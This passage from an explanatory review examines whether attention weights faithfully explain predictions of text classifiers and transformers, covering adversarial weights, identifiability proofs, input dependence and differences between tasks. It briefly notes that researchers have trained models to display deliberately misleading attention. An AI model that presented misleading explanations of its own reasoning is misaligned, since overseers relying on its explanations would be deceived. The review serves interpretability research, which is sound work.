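Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. If both heatmaps fit the prediction equally well, showing a user only the first is misleading.

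### Are the alternatives real explanations?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. In a trained network, one component computes them from the hidden states, and its parameters are learned together with those of the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from this component and set them by hand. This showed what the output layer would do with an average dominated by "was", but not that any trained network would compute such weights for this review. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that disconnecting the weights removes the link that made people treat attention as an explanation.

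Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that the search for alternative weights was bound to succeed because it had so much freedom. A two-label classifier reduces the 179 weights of an average IMDb review to one number, so many different sets of weights can produce the same number. The search also treated each review separately. It could put the weight on "was" in one review and on any other convenient word in the next, while a real attention component has to apply the same parameters to every review. In the question-answering examples, they noticed that the new weights had selected another occurrence of the correct word, which is hardly a different explanation of the answer.

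Their third objection was that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false, and a heatmap may be offered as one explanation rather than the only one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) describes a case where this is plausible. A film review may contain several passages that are each favourable enough to settle the classification, so a high weight on any of them would suffice. The example of "waste" and "was" fits this less well because "was" expresses no opinion, although its hidden state may contain information about other words.

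The objection about freedom seems to me the most damaging to the search as an experiment, but it leaves open the empirical question of how different the weights can be if a real network has to compute them.

### Do these models need attention at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on six of the two-label datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention. They first trained a version of the model that gives every token the same weight. If this version performs as well as the original, the task does not require learned weights. The table gives F1 scores.

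| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, the learned weights improve the score by only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and left both news datasets out of their further tests. They kept SST as a borderline case.

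This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from those datasets, but it also shows a problem with relying on heatmaps. The AG News model with learned weights produces a heatmap for every article, and nothing in the heatmap shows that those weights were almost unnecessary. Finding that out requires training a second model. Even then, the comparison shows only that a model can do without learned weights, and the original model may still rely on its own.

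### How much do the weights vary anyway?

A divergence of 0.6 is less notable if ordinary retraining produces similarly large differences. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight models with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters, and compared their attention weights with the original model's. On SST the attention weights were surprisingly stable, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace's search found are unusual for that dataset. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the diagnosis already varied a lot between seeds, so the search results for those patients are less notable.

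This variation means that a heatmap cannot be read as a fact about the patient's record, since retraining the model may produce a heatmap that highlights other words. It does not prove that any of the heatmaps is wrong, because each seed produces a different network, and two networks may reach the same diagnosis in different ways.

### Training a network to disagree

To find alternative weights that a network really computes, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, encoder and attention layer included. They rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions and for using different weights. For each input, the quantity to minimise was

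$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the new model, *b* is the original, and λ sets how much a difference in weights counts relative to a difference in predictions. Because one set of parameters has to serve for the whole dataset, the new model cannot choose convenient weights for each text in isolation.

In the table, training with λ at 0 only rewards the new model for matching the original predictions, while setting λ to 0.001 also rewards it for using different attention weights. The distances are averages over the test inputs.

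| Dataset | λ | F1 | Distance between predictions (TVD) | Divergence between weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Anaemia | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| SST | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDb | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDb | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

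On IMDb, the average divergence rises from 0.04 to 0.62 while the F1 score stays almost the same. On SST, changing the weights barely reduces performance. The diabetes model loses accuracy at this setting, but with λ at 0.0002 it reaches a divergence of 0.41 and matches the original's F1 score of 0.775.

So very different weights are possible even when a real network computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they thought Jain and Wallace's earlier search considerably exaggerated how easy. For the same distance between predictions, the search found weights that differed much more from the originals than those of their trained models. In a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary token, while the trained model gave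 several tokens weights above 0.1.

Researchers have also trained models to display misleading attention on purpose.

### Can another network use the weights?

The remaining test checks whether the original weights contain something that the adversarial ones lack. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word without information from the others. They imposed a fixed set of attention weights on this network for each text, in both training and testing. If the imposed weights highlight useful words, the network should perform well. The adversarial weights come from the models trained with λ = 0.001, and the figures are again F1 scores.

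| Imposed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned for itself. It mostly did poorly with the adversarial weights. On SST and IMDb they were even worse than equal weights, although the adversarial LSTM itself classified IMDb reviews with an F1 score of 0.905. Anaemia is the exception, where the simple network scored 0.932 with the adversarial weights and 0.931 with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the dataset having mostly positive examples, and to many of those containing a handful of telltale words, which make it hard for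 an adversary to find useful replacement weights. The adversarial weights also differed less from the originals on this dataset than on the others.

This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. A simple network that sees one word at a time can use them, so they must contain information about which words are useful for the task. But weights that help this second network may not explain how the original LSTM makes its predictions. The LSTM can move information between positions, so it may use the hidden state at a highly weighted word for information other than the word itself. The weights also reflect some context, because the network that computed them had read the whole text.

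Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients and leave-one-out convincing. They also confirmed that alternative weights exist for LSTM models on some classification tasks, and said this should give pause to anyone looking for the "one true, faithful" account of how a model connects input and output. They defended attention partly by using a looser meaning of explanation. Under the stricter meaning, they agreed that analysing attention does not reveal how a model's inputs relate to its outputs if the model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction.

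### Why long texts make weights non-unique in transformers

The two-label recurrent models reduce a long vector to a single score, so different attention weights can easily have the same effect on the prediction. In a transformer, different weights can even give the same attention head output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for texts that are long compared with the head's value vectors. If the head's output stays the same, so does everything computed from it, which makes the predictions identical rather than just within 0.01 of each other.

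They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Take the weights that one position assigns to the *n* tokens of a text, written as a row *a* of *n* numbers. Each token contributes a vector, which is its value after multiplication by the head's output matrix, and these vectors form the *n* rows of a matrix *T*. The head's output at this position is *aT*. If we add a change *ã* to the weights, the result is a valid alternative when three conditions hold:

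$$\tilde a\,T = 0 \qquad\quad \sum_i \tilde a_i = 0 \qquad\quad a_i + \tilde a_i \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The new weights must produce the same output, sum to 1, and be nonnegative. If the head's value vectors have $d_v$ entries, keeping the output the same imposes at most $d_v$ independent equations, and keeping the sum at 1 adds one more. With *n* weights, this leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which they can change.

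The opening example has three tokens and values with one entry, so there is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 such direction, (1, 1, −2). The original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an output of 1.8. Adding 0.1 times this direction changes the weights to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the output is still 1.8. A larger step would make the third weight negative. But because a softmax makes every original weight positive, we can always take a small enough step without making any weight negative. Every smaller step also gives valid weights, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

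Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer released in 2018 whose value vectors have 64 entries per head. For any text longer than 65 tokens, different attention weights can give the same head output. With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing that output. For a head with 128 entries and a text of 10,000 tokens, there would be at least 9,871.

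The infinitely many alternatives need not differ much from the original weights. Brunner and colleagues point out that if a direction lowers a token's weight when that weight is already near zero, only a tiny step is possible. Softmax weights are often concentrated on a few tokens, so some alternatives may be indistinguishable from the original on a heatmap. The proof shows that alternatives exist but not how far they can be from the original, which Jain and Wallace measured.

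The proof also doesn't account for Jain and Wallace's results on short texts. Their SST sentences average 19 tokens, and their LSTM's hidden states had at least 128 entries, so normally only one set of weights could produce a given averaged vector. The alternative weights must have produced a different average, which the output layer turned into nearly the same probability.

### Could the head have produced the alternatives?

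Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a network has to compute its weights also applies to Brunner and colleagues' proof. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) noted in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof covers only how a head uses its weights, not how it obtains them. A head computes its weights from the dot products of queries and keys, which restricts the weights it can produce.

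The restriction is on the rank of the table of attention scores, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If queries and keys have $d_k$ entries, the rank cannot exceed $d_k$, however long the text is. Taking logarithms of any set of weights recovers the scores, up to a constant added to each row. The model can therefore produce a proposed alternative only if some choice of these constants gives a table of rank $d_k$ or less.

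Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb reviews, with keys of length $d_k = 64$. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' three conditions. Every alternative required a table of higher rank than the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, and that shorter keys make them more identifiable.

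The experiment does not rule out attainable alternatives. A random change to a large table almost always gives it full rank, so random samples would probably fail even if some carefully chosen alternative would pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out such alternatives, and they still described the weights as prone to non-uniqueness.

They also changed the model's design to reduce the problem. In one version, each head's value vectors had 512 entries instead of 64, and the model added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. This made the weights unique for IMDb texts of up to about 380 tokens. The theoretical limit is 512, but the limit in practice is lower because the vectors of related words are more likely to be combinations of one another in longer texts. With 64 entries in the keys, the new version was more accurate than the standard one on all ten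 datasets they tried, for example 0.877 against 0.803 on IMDb. However, it also had more parameters, and these were single-layer classifiers trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence of how such a change would affect a large language model.

### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues proposed to keep the standard transformer and correct the heatmap. They split each row of weights into a part that *T* turns into zero and a part that produces the output. They called the second part effective attention:

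$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{projection\ of\ } a \mathrm{\ onto\ } \{x : xT = 0\}$$

In the opening example, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.43, 0.29). Multiplying these numbers by the values 1, 3 and 2 and adding the results gives 2, the same output as the original weights. But the three numbers sum to 0.86 rather than 1, and effective attention can also be negative, so it can't be read as each input's share of the attention.

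For BERT, effective and raw attention were identical on texts below 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew towards 128. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked at the marker that separates two passages, but effective attention did not. In one head, applied to a passage about the children of soldiers, raw attention concentrated on such markers and on nearby words. Effective attention instead showed a connection between the verb "make" and the pronoun "them", 48 positions away, which refers to the same children as the object of "make". Brunner and colleagues warned against extrapolating from this one example.

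*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021), a follow-up on BERT, argues that if effective attention and the actual weights lead to different interpretations, effective attention is better for studying transformers because its definition ties it more closely to the output. That is correct, but in the small example, the third token has an effective attention of 0.29 even when its actual weight is 0. Effective attention depends only on the values and the output, which makes it unique but also means it cannot show which of the possible sets of weights the head used.

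Naim and Asher tried to make the corrected weights easier to read. Their "efficient attention" also removes the part that has no effect on the output, but keeps the sum of the weights at 1. In the opening example, it turns both sets of weights into 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. Naim and Asher also found fairly even weights in their experiments, and offered this as a reason why models with equal weights perform so well. The result may be unique, but a heatmap on which all tokens look alike explains little about the prediction.

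Efficient attention can be negative, although they claimed it never is, so it is not always a proper set of shares. For example, with values of 1, −1 and 0 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33.

Their experiments used Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent design, not a transformer. On IMDb, AG News and SST, they reported that the original weights and adversarial weights that gave similar predictions had nearly the same efficient attention. For short texts, this is hard to reconcile with their own proof that efficient attention leaves unique weights unchanged. The weights for a typical SST sentence should normally be unique, so two different sets should stay different.

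### What non-uniqueness proves

If a head computed the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), its output of 2 came from the first two tokens, even though the weights (0, 0, 1) would also have given 2. So the existence of other weights that give the same output does not by itself show that the original weights misdescribe the step in which the network used them.

Finding different weights that give the same prediction does refute a stronger claim that readers may infer from a heatmap, namely that the prediction would have changed if the weight had been elsewhere. Naim and Asher regard such counterfactual statements as essential to a faithful explanation, and this one is false for many inputs in the recurrent models. If a bank tells an applicant "the model refused you because it focused on your debts", it implies that a different focus might have led to a different decision. The bank can't justify this from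 the heatmap alone if a very different set of weights gives the same refusal.

How much this matters also depends on how the alternative attention weights were produced. If changing the weights by hand for a single text leaves the prediction the same, the output layer is insensitive to that change. An adversarially trained network shows that the same architecture can reach nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, but it is a different network, so its heatmap is not evidence of how the original works.

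Even unique weights would not necessarily explain a prediction. For a sentence of 30 tokens in BERT, only one set of weights can produce a given head's output, provided that no token's vector is a linear combination of the others. A reader could then calculate from that output exactly how much weight each position received, but still not know what information the hidden state at that position contained.

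## How does dependence on the input limit what a weight can tell?

A linear regression that predicts loan defaults has one coefficient for debt, and it applies to every applicant. An attention model computes new weights for each text, so a heatmap of those weights describes only one application. The word "debt" may get a weight of 0.4 in that application and 0.02 in the next.

Averaging a word's attention weights over many texts does not give a coefficient for that word, because the weights in each text always sum to 1. If all tokens had equal weights, each would get about 0.053 in a 19-token SST sentence and 0.006 in a 179-token IMDb review. A word that occurs mostly in short texts would have a higher average just because those texts are short.

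### How other tokens change a weight

In the worked example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a weight of 0.67. The table shows what happens if the three original scores stay the same and we add either one token that matches the query as well as the first token does, or 1,000 tokens that match it very badly, each with a score of −6.

| Token | Score | Original weight | With one more token of score 2 | With 1,000 more tokens of score −6 |
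|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Added text | | | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Adding one token that matches the query well lowers the first token's weight more than adding a thousand that match badly. Whatever is added, the first token still has about 2.7 times the weight of the second, because that ratio depends only on the difference between their scores. Two weights in the same row of attention can therefore be compared, but a weight of 0.67 in one text and 0.40 in another may reflect the same match between query and key.

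A token's weight can shrink in a very long text even if no other token scores highly. If 100 other tokens all have a score of 0, a relevant token needs a score of 4.6 to keep half of the weight. With 10,000 others, it needs 9.2. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that, in general, the relevant token's advantage in score has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *LaPA²* (2025) studies the effect on a fixed-length prefix that steers a model's writing. If scores are on average the same at every position, a 10-token prefix gets a tenth of the weight in a text of 100 tokens and a hundredth in a text of 1,000.

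Real models do not give every position the same score, and Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that this greatly affects how well they retrieve a fact from a long text. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five open language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or made up of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B still had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99. With competing statements, its accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

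Liu also measured how much weight the hidden statement received in the eight heads that gave it the most when nothing surrounded it. Across the five models, this weight fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31 when competing statements filled the text, and the answers got worse. The logarithm of the weight explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much the correct code's probability fell, while the logarithm of the text's length explained at most 8 per cent. This gives some support for attention weights, at least in heads chosen this way. But Liu did not change the weights to test whether the answers would change too, and in texts without a conflicting code the weight explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variation.

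The relation also had a threshold on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the probability of the correct code hardly changed until the statement's weight had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its original level. The model can therefore give the same answer even when a heatmap shows the statement half as bright. Leave-one-out would treat the two cases alike, because removing the statement removes the model's only source for the code in both.

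### Small edits

An edit to the input counts against attention as an explanation only if the weights change while the answer and the reasons for it stay the same. *AttnDiff* (2026) changed single words in prompts to create contradictions and compared the attention weights before and after in every layer and head. The weights changed in similar ways in models derived from the same original, such as Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-2-7B, and in different ways in unrelated models, so the pattern of changes can serve as a fingerprint of a model's origin. This makes it unlikely that the changes are just noise. However, the edits also changed what the prompts meant, so a faithful explanation should change too.

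*Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt* (2026) examines questions with an unclear reference. In one, a company invests 20 per cent of "it", where "it" could be $2,000 or $300. Clarifying such questions moved attention weight away from common function words and attention sinks and towards the words that mattered for the answer.

Older experiments on text classifiers come closer to a fair test. In an example from *SEAT* (2022), a model trained to withstand altered words kept its prediction after a slight change to the input's word vectors, but its attention weights still shifted noticeably. An ordinary attention model was likely to switch to the wrong class after the same change, so its shifted weights may have reflected a change in how it processed the text.

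Even when the output stays the same, the weights may have moved for a good reason. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) splits the effect of an altered prompt on a language model into a part that comes from the attention weights and a part that comes from the values. The paper applies the split approximately, to whole segments of text. For a single head with outputs *o* before and *o′* after the change, it is exact:

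$$o' - o = \sum_i (\alpha'_i - \alpha_i)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_i \alpha'_i\,(v'_i - v_i)$$

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 1 and 3, which gives an output of 1.8. A paraphrase changes both weights to 0.5 and the second value to 2.6. The change in weights raises the output by 0.2, and the change in value then lowers it by 0.2, so the output is still 1.8. Both heatmaps correctly show the weights the head used, but a reader who saw only the heatmaps could not tell that the second value had also changed.

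### Positive and negative cases in the diabetes data

Attention weights may also explain some of a model's predictions better than others. The clearest example is Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier. When they shuffled its attention weights, predictions that a patient was diabetic often changed considerably, while predictions that a patient was not diabetic mostly stayed the same. When they searched for very different weights that gave the same prediction, they usually found them for negative cases, but the weights they found for positive cases were much closer to the originals.

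Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops if the model gives those words too little weight. This could happen, for example, if "insulin" in a 100-word discharge summary added 12 points times its attention weight to the classifier's score, and each of the other words added −2 points times its own.

| Summary | Weights | Score | Probability of diabetes |
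|---|---|---|---|
| With "insulin" | 0.5 on "insulin", the rest shared equally | 5 | 0.99 |
| With "insulin" | 0.5 on another word, the rest shared equally | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Without "insulin" | Any | −2 | 0.12 |

The prediction for the positive summary depends on where the weight goes, but the negative summary contains no sign of diabetes, so its prediction is the same for every possible heatmap.

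A heatmap cannot show this absence. The weights have to sum to 1, so some words will look bright even if none of them matters to the prediction. Leave-one-out scores don't have to sum to 1. In the example's negative summary, removing any word leaves the average at −2, so every word correctly gets an importance of zero. This disadvantage of attention affects many patients, since about four in five summaries in the test set belong to people without the diagnosis, the same group whose weights varied so much between random seeds in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments.

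Jain and Wallace called the positive diabetes cases an exception to their general finding. These cases show that how well attention explains a model may vary from one input to another, even for one model on one task. A doctor could have some reason to trust the heatmap for a patient classified as diabetic and very little reason to trust it for the next patient, even though the two heatmaps would look equally informative.

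### How much do the weights depend on the input at all?

The difficulty so far has been that weights change from text to text, but in many heads they hardly change. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues tested how much the dependence on the input matters by removing it. For each attention head, they averaged its table of weights over many texts and used this average for every input. A token still received information from other tokens, but in proportions that depended only on position, not on the words.

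They did this with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three transformers from 2018 to 2021, each in two sizes. To keep the models from adapting, they froze all parameters and trained only a small classifier on the hidden states. The six tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI), finding names, and labelling parts of speech.

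Performance fell by 8 per cent on average when every head was fixed. When half were fixed, it hardly fell in most cases and sometimes rose. The table gives the results for the smaller RoBERTa model. The last column is for a version in which each token draws only on itself, so no information passes between words.

| Task | Normal attention | Fixed average weights | No exchange between words |
|---|---|---|---|
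| CoLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Hassid and colleagues state that no loss exceeded 20 per cent, but the drop on CoLA from 0.47 to 0.31 is about a third of the original score, so the limit probably refers to percentage points. Some of the small losses are also less impressive when compared with the last column. On MRPC, the model reaches 0.80 without any exchange between words, so there was little to lose. On MNLI, fixed weights recover only 0.06 of the 0.15 that normal attention adds. Fixed weights do best at finding names, where they recover 0.34 of 0.37. Neighbouring words probably help most there, and they are always in the same relative position.

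The averaged tables support that explanation. In about 90 per cent of them, tokens gave most of their weight to themselves or their neighbours. In about 40 per cent of the tables, most of the weight went to the markers that the model adds to every text. On the other tasks, averages from the MNLI texts also worked about as well as averages from those tasks' own texts.

In a single heatmap from one of these heads, a bright line between two neighbouring words may seem to reveal something about the sentence, even though the head would have linked any two words in those positions. Comparing the heatmap with the head's average over many inputs would expose this, and is easy to do.

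The experiment does not prove that the original models did not use what their weights picked out. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier for each altered model, and it could make up for some of the loss. Performance fell much more when the models had to predict missing words, the task they were originally trained on. Better models also lost more than weaker ones, so the strongest language models of 2026 might lose more than 8 per cent.

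Newer evidence suggests that part of the attention pattern persists across inputs. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a layer in Qwen3-4B where the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes extremely large. From then on, its direction is nearly the same for every input, and so is the token's key. This, they argue, makes attention patterns more alike across inputs. When they suppressed some of the dominant entries before attention, a fine-tuned version of the model improved slightly, for instance from 53.8 to 54.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The finding mainly concerns one token per text, so the remaining weights may still vary with the input.

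### Similar weights, opposite outcomes

If attention explained why a language model obeys an instruction in one case and breaks it in another, the weights should differ between the two cases. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this by instructing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a certain word. The model had to answer 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", with a single word, and the instruction ruled out the obvious answer, in this case "Paris".

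Rana first measured the probability that the model would give the obvious answer without the instruction. The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of its answers when this probability was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 0.8. A plausible explanation is that naming the word draws attention to it, so the model attends to "Paris" and too little to "do not".

The table compares failures and successes among the prompts with a probability of at least 0.8. It shows the weight each part of the prompt received when the model began its answer, averaged over all heads and layers.

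| Part of the prompt | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The attention weights are practically the same in the failures and the successes. But the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by only 0.19 on average when it failed, compared with 0.90 when it succeeded.

Over all 2,500 prompts, the forbidden word received more weight than "do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes. Someone who inspected only the failures would therefore mistake the pattern for strong evidence that attention to the word had caused them. The first version of Rana's paper sorted failures into types without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes, a mistake the revised version corrects. Another sign partly separated the two groups, as the instruction raised the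 forbidden word's probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes.

Rana found the difference in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward networks there pushed harder towards the forbidden word and the attention layers pushed against it less, even though the attention weights on the instruction were very similar.

Averaging over all heads could hide a few that respond differently, and Rana did not test individual heads. The three parts of the prompt in the table also received less than a quarter of the total weight together. Some attention weights in this model might therefore still explain its failures, but the result rules out the simple approach of averaging the weights and looking at which part of the instruction received the most.

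### Do other explanations have the same problem?

Gradients and leave-one-out scores also depend on the input. Removing "not" reverses the classification of "not a good film" but may not affect that of "whether or not you like westerns, this is a good film". The scores should differ, because the word matters more in the first text. Any local explanation has to vary with the input if the model treats inputs differently, so variation alone is not a reason to reject attention weights.

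Leave-one-out can also underrate a word because of other words in the text, if one of them has a similar meaning. But a softmax lowers a token's weight whenever other tokens are added and its own score stays the same, even if the added tokens have no bearing on the answer. A word's leave-one-out score changes only if the added text changes how much the model's output depends on that word.

Because attention weights depend on the input, a single heatmap cannot support a general conclusion about the model. An auditor who sees that the postcode has a low weight in one loan application cannot infer that the model ignores postcodes. Looking at more heatmaps helps only if they include the right comparison, as can be seen from the 93 per cent of successes in Rana's study.

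Explanations that pool many inputs can be fairly robust. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces circuits in language models that grade texts. A circuit is the set of connections inside a model that carry most of a certain behaviour. After the grading instruction for MNLI was reworded, the 200 most important connections in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 74.9 per cent with the original ones. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than using new data would. For a single prompt, the agreement could be much lower.

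Instability is a separate problem, and it affects other explanation methods as well as attention. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an almost invisible change to an input can drastically alter several gradient-based explanations while the prediction stays nearly the same. This happens because a common building block of neural networks outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. When its input rises from −0.001 to 0.001, its output rises only from 0 to 0.001, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Both gradients are correct, but a heatmap based on them could change completely. Replacing attention with plain gradients may therefore not solve the instability.

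A heatmap can also be stable without being faithful, as *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) points out for models that process images and text. For example, the fixed weights that Hassid and colleagues put into RoBERTa would produce identical heatmaps for a positive and a negative review of the same length.

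## Why do the findings differ between tasks and between models?

Most of the early evidence against attention came from models that classify a single text, such as a film review or a news article. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that this choice of task explained the negative results, and that attention weights do reflect a model's reasoning when it compares two texts or translates one.

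### Replacing the weights on three kinds of task

Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent models with additive attention on single-text classification, on paired-text tasks (natural language inference and question answering) and on translation between English and German. They replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights, random weights or a shuffled copy of the learned weights. They tested equal and random weights both in models that had them throughout training and use, and in models that were trained normally and had their weights replaced only afterwards.

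The table shows the percentage accuracy with learned weights and the change in points after each replacement. The last two rows are translation datasets, which are scored in BLEU instead of accuracy.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights in use only | Shuffled weights in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
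| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

When attention weights were equal in both training and use, Vashishth and colleagues reported an average relative loss in performance of 49.5 per cent for paired-text tasks, 51.2 per cent for translation and 0.1 per cent for single-text tasks. The last figure doesn't match their own results, which show an average loss of about 0.5 points, or 0.6 per cent of the original accuracy, but either figure is far smaller than the losses on the other tasks. Random weights had much the same effect as equal ones.

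However, the single-text models did use their weights, even though another model could have done nearly as well without them. Switching normally trained models to equal weights lowered their scores by 6.3 points on both IMDb and Yelp. Shuffling the weights lowered the Yelp model's score by 7.8 points and that of a hierarchical version by 10.7.

### Is single-text attention only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues explained the contrast by comparing how the models compute their attention scores. In a single-text model, the score of token *i* depends only on its own hidden state $h_i$ and on parameters that stay the same for every text. In a paired-text model, it also depends on *h′*, the final hidden state of the other text:

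$$\text{single text: } s_i = c\cdot\tanh(W h_i + b) \qquad\quad \text{paired texts: } s_i = c\cdot\tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 h')$$

A gate is a component that multiplies a signal by a number computed from that same signal, letting more or less of it through. Its general form is $f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Vashishth and colleagues turned this into single-text attention by letting *f* leave the hidden states unchanged, using the score formula for *g*, and replacing σ with a softmax. The same steps do not work for paired texts or translation, where the score needs information from outside the signal. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that the weights of a single-text model "cannot be interpreted as attention" and therefore do not reflect the reasoning behind its predictions.

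The proof identifies a real difference. In a single-text model, two tokens with the same hidden state always get the same score, whatever else is in the text. But a gate can still help explain a prediction. If it excludes a word from the average, that is part of how the model reached its prediction, which is the kind of information people want from a heatmap. A gate can also be essential to a model. On the single-text diabetes task, Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word network did far worse with equal weights than with learned ones.

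*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) uses artificial tasks in which attention weights could be a perfect explanation. Each input had nine segments, of which one determined the correct class and the other eight were irrelevant. The network scored each segment separately, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and classified the weighted average. In one of these tasks, a simple scoring rule could have given the decisive segment the highest weight every time and let the network classify every input correctly.

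The trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy, but its highest weight was on the decisive segment only about 67 per cent of the time. For one of the three classes, it tended to give the background more weight. The classifier could still recognise that class because its averages differed from those of the other two. This shows that training for accuracy may produce misleading weights even when there are weights that are correctly placed and give accurate results. The task was tiny, with two numbers per segment and 200 training examples, so the result does not show how often this happens in practice.

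### What equal weights take away from a paired-text model

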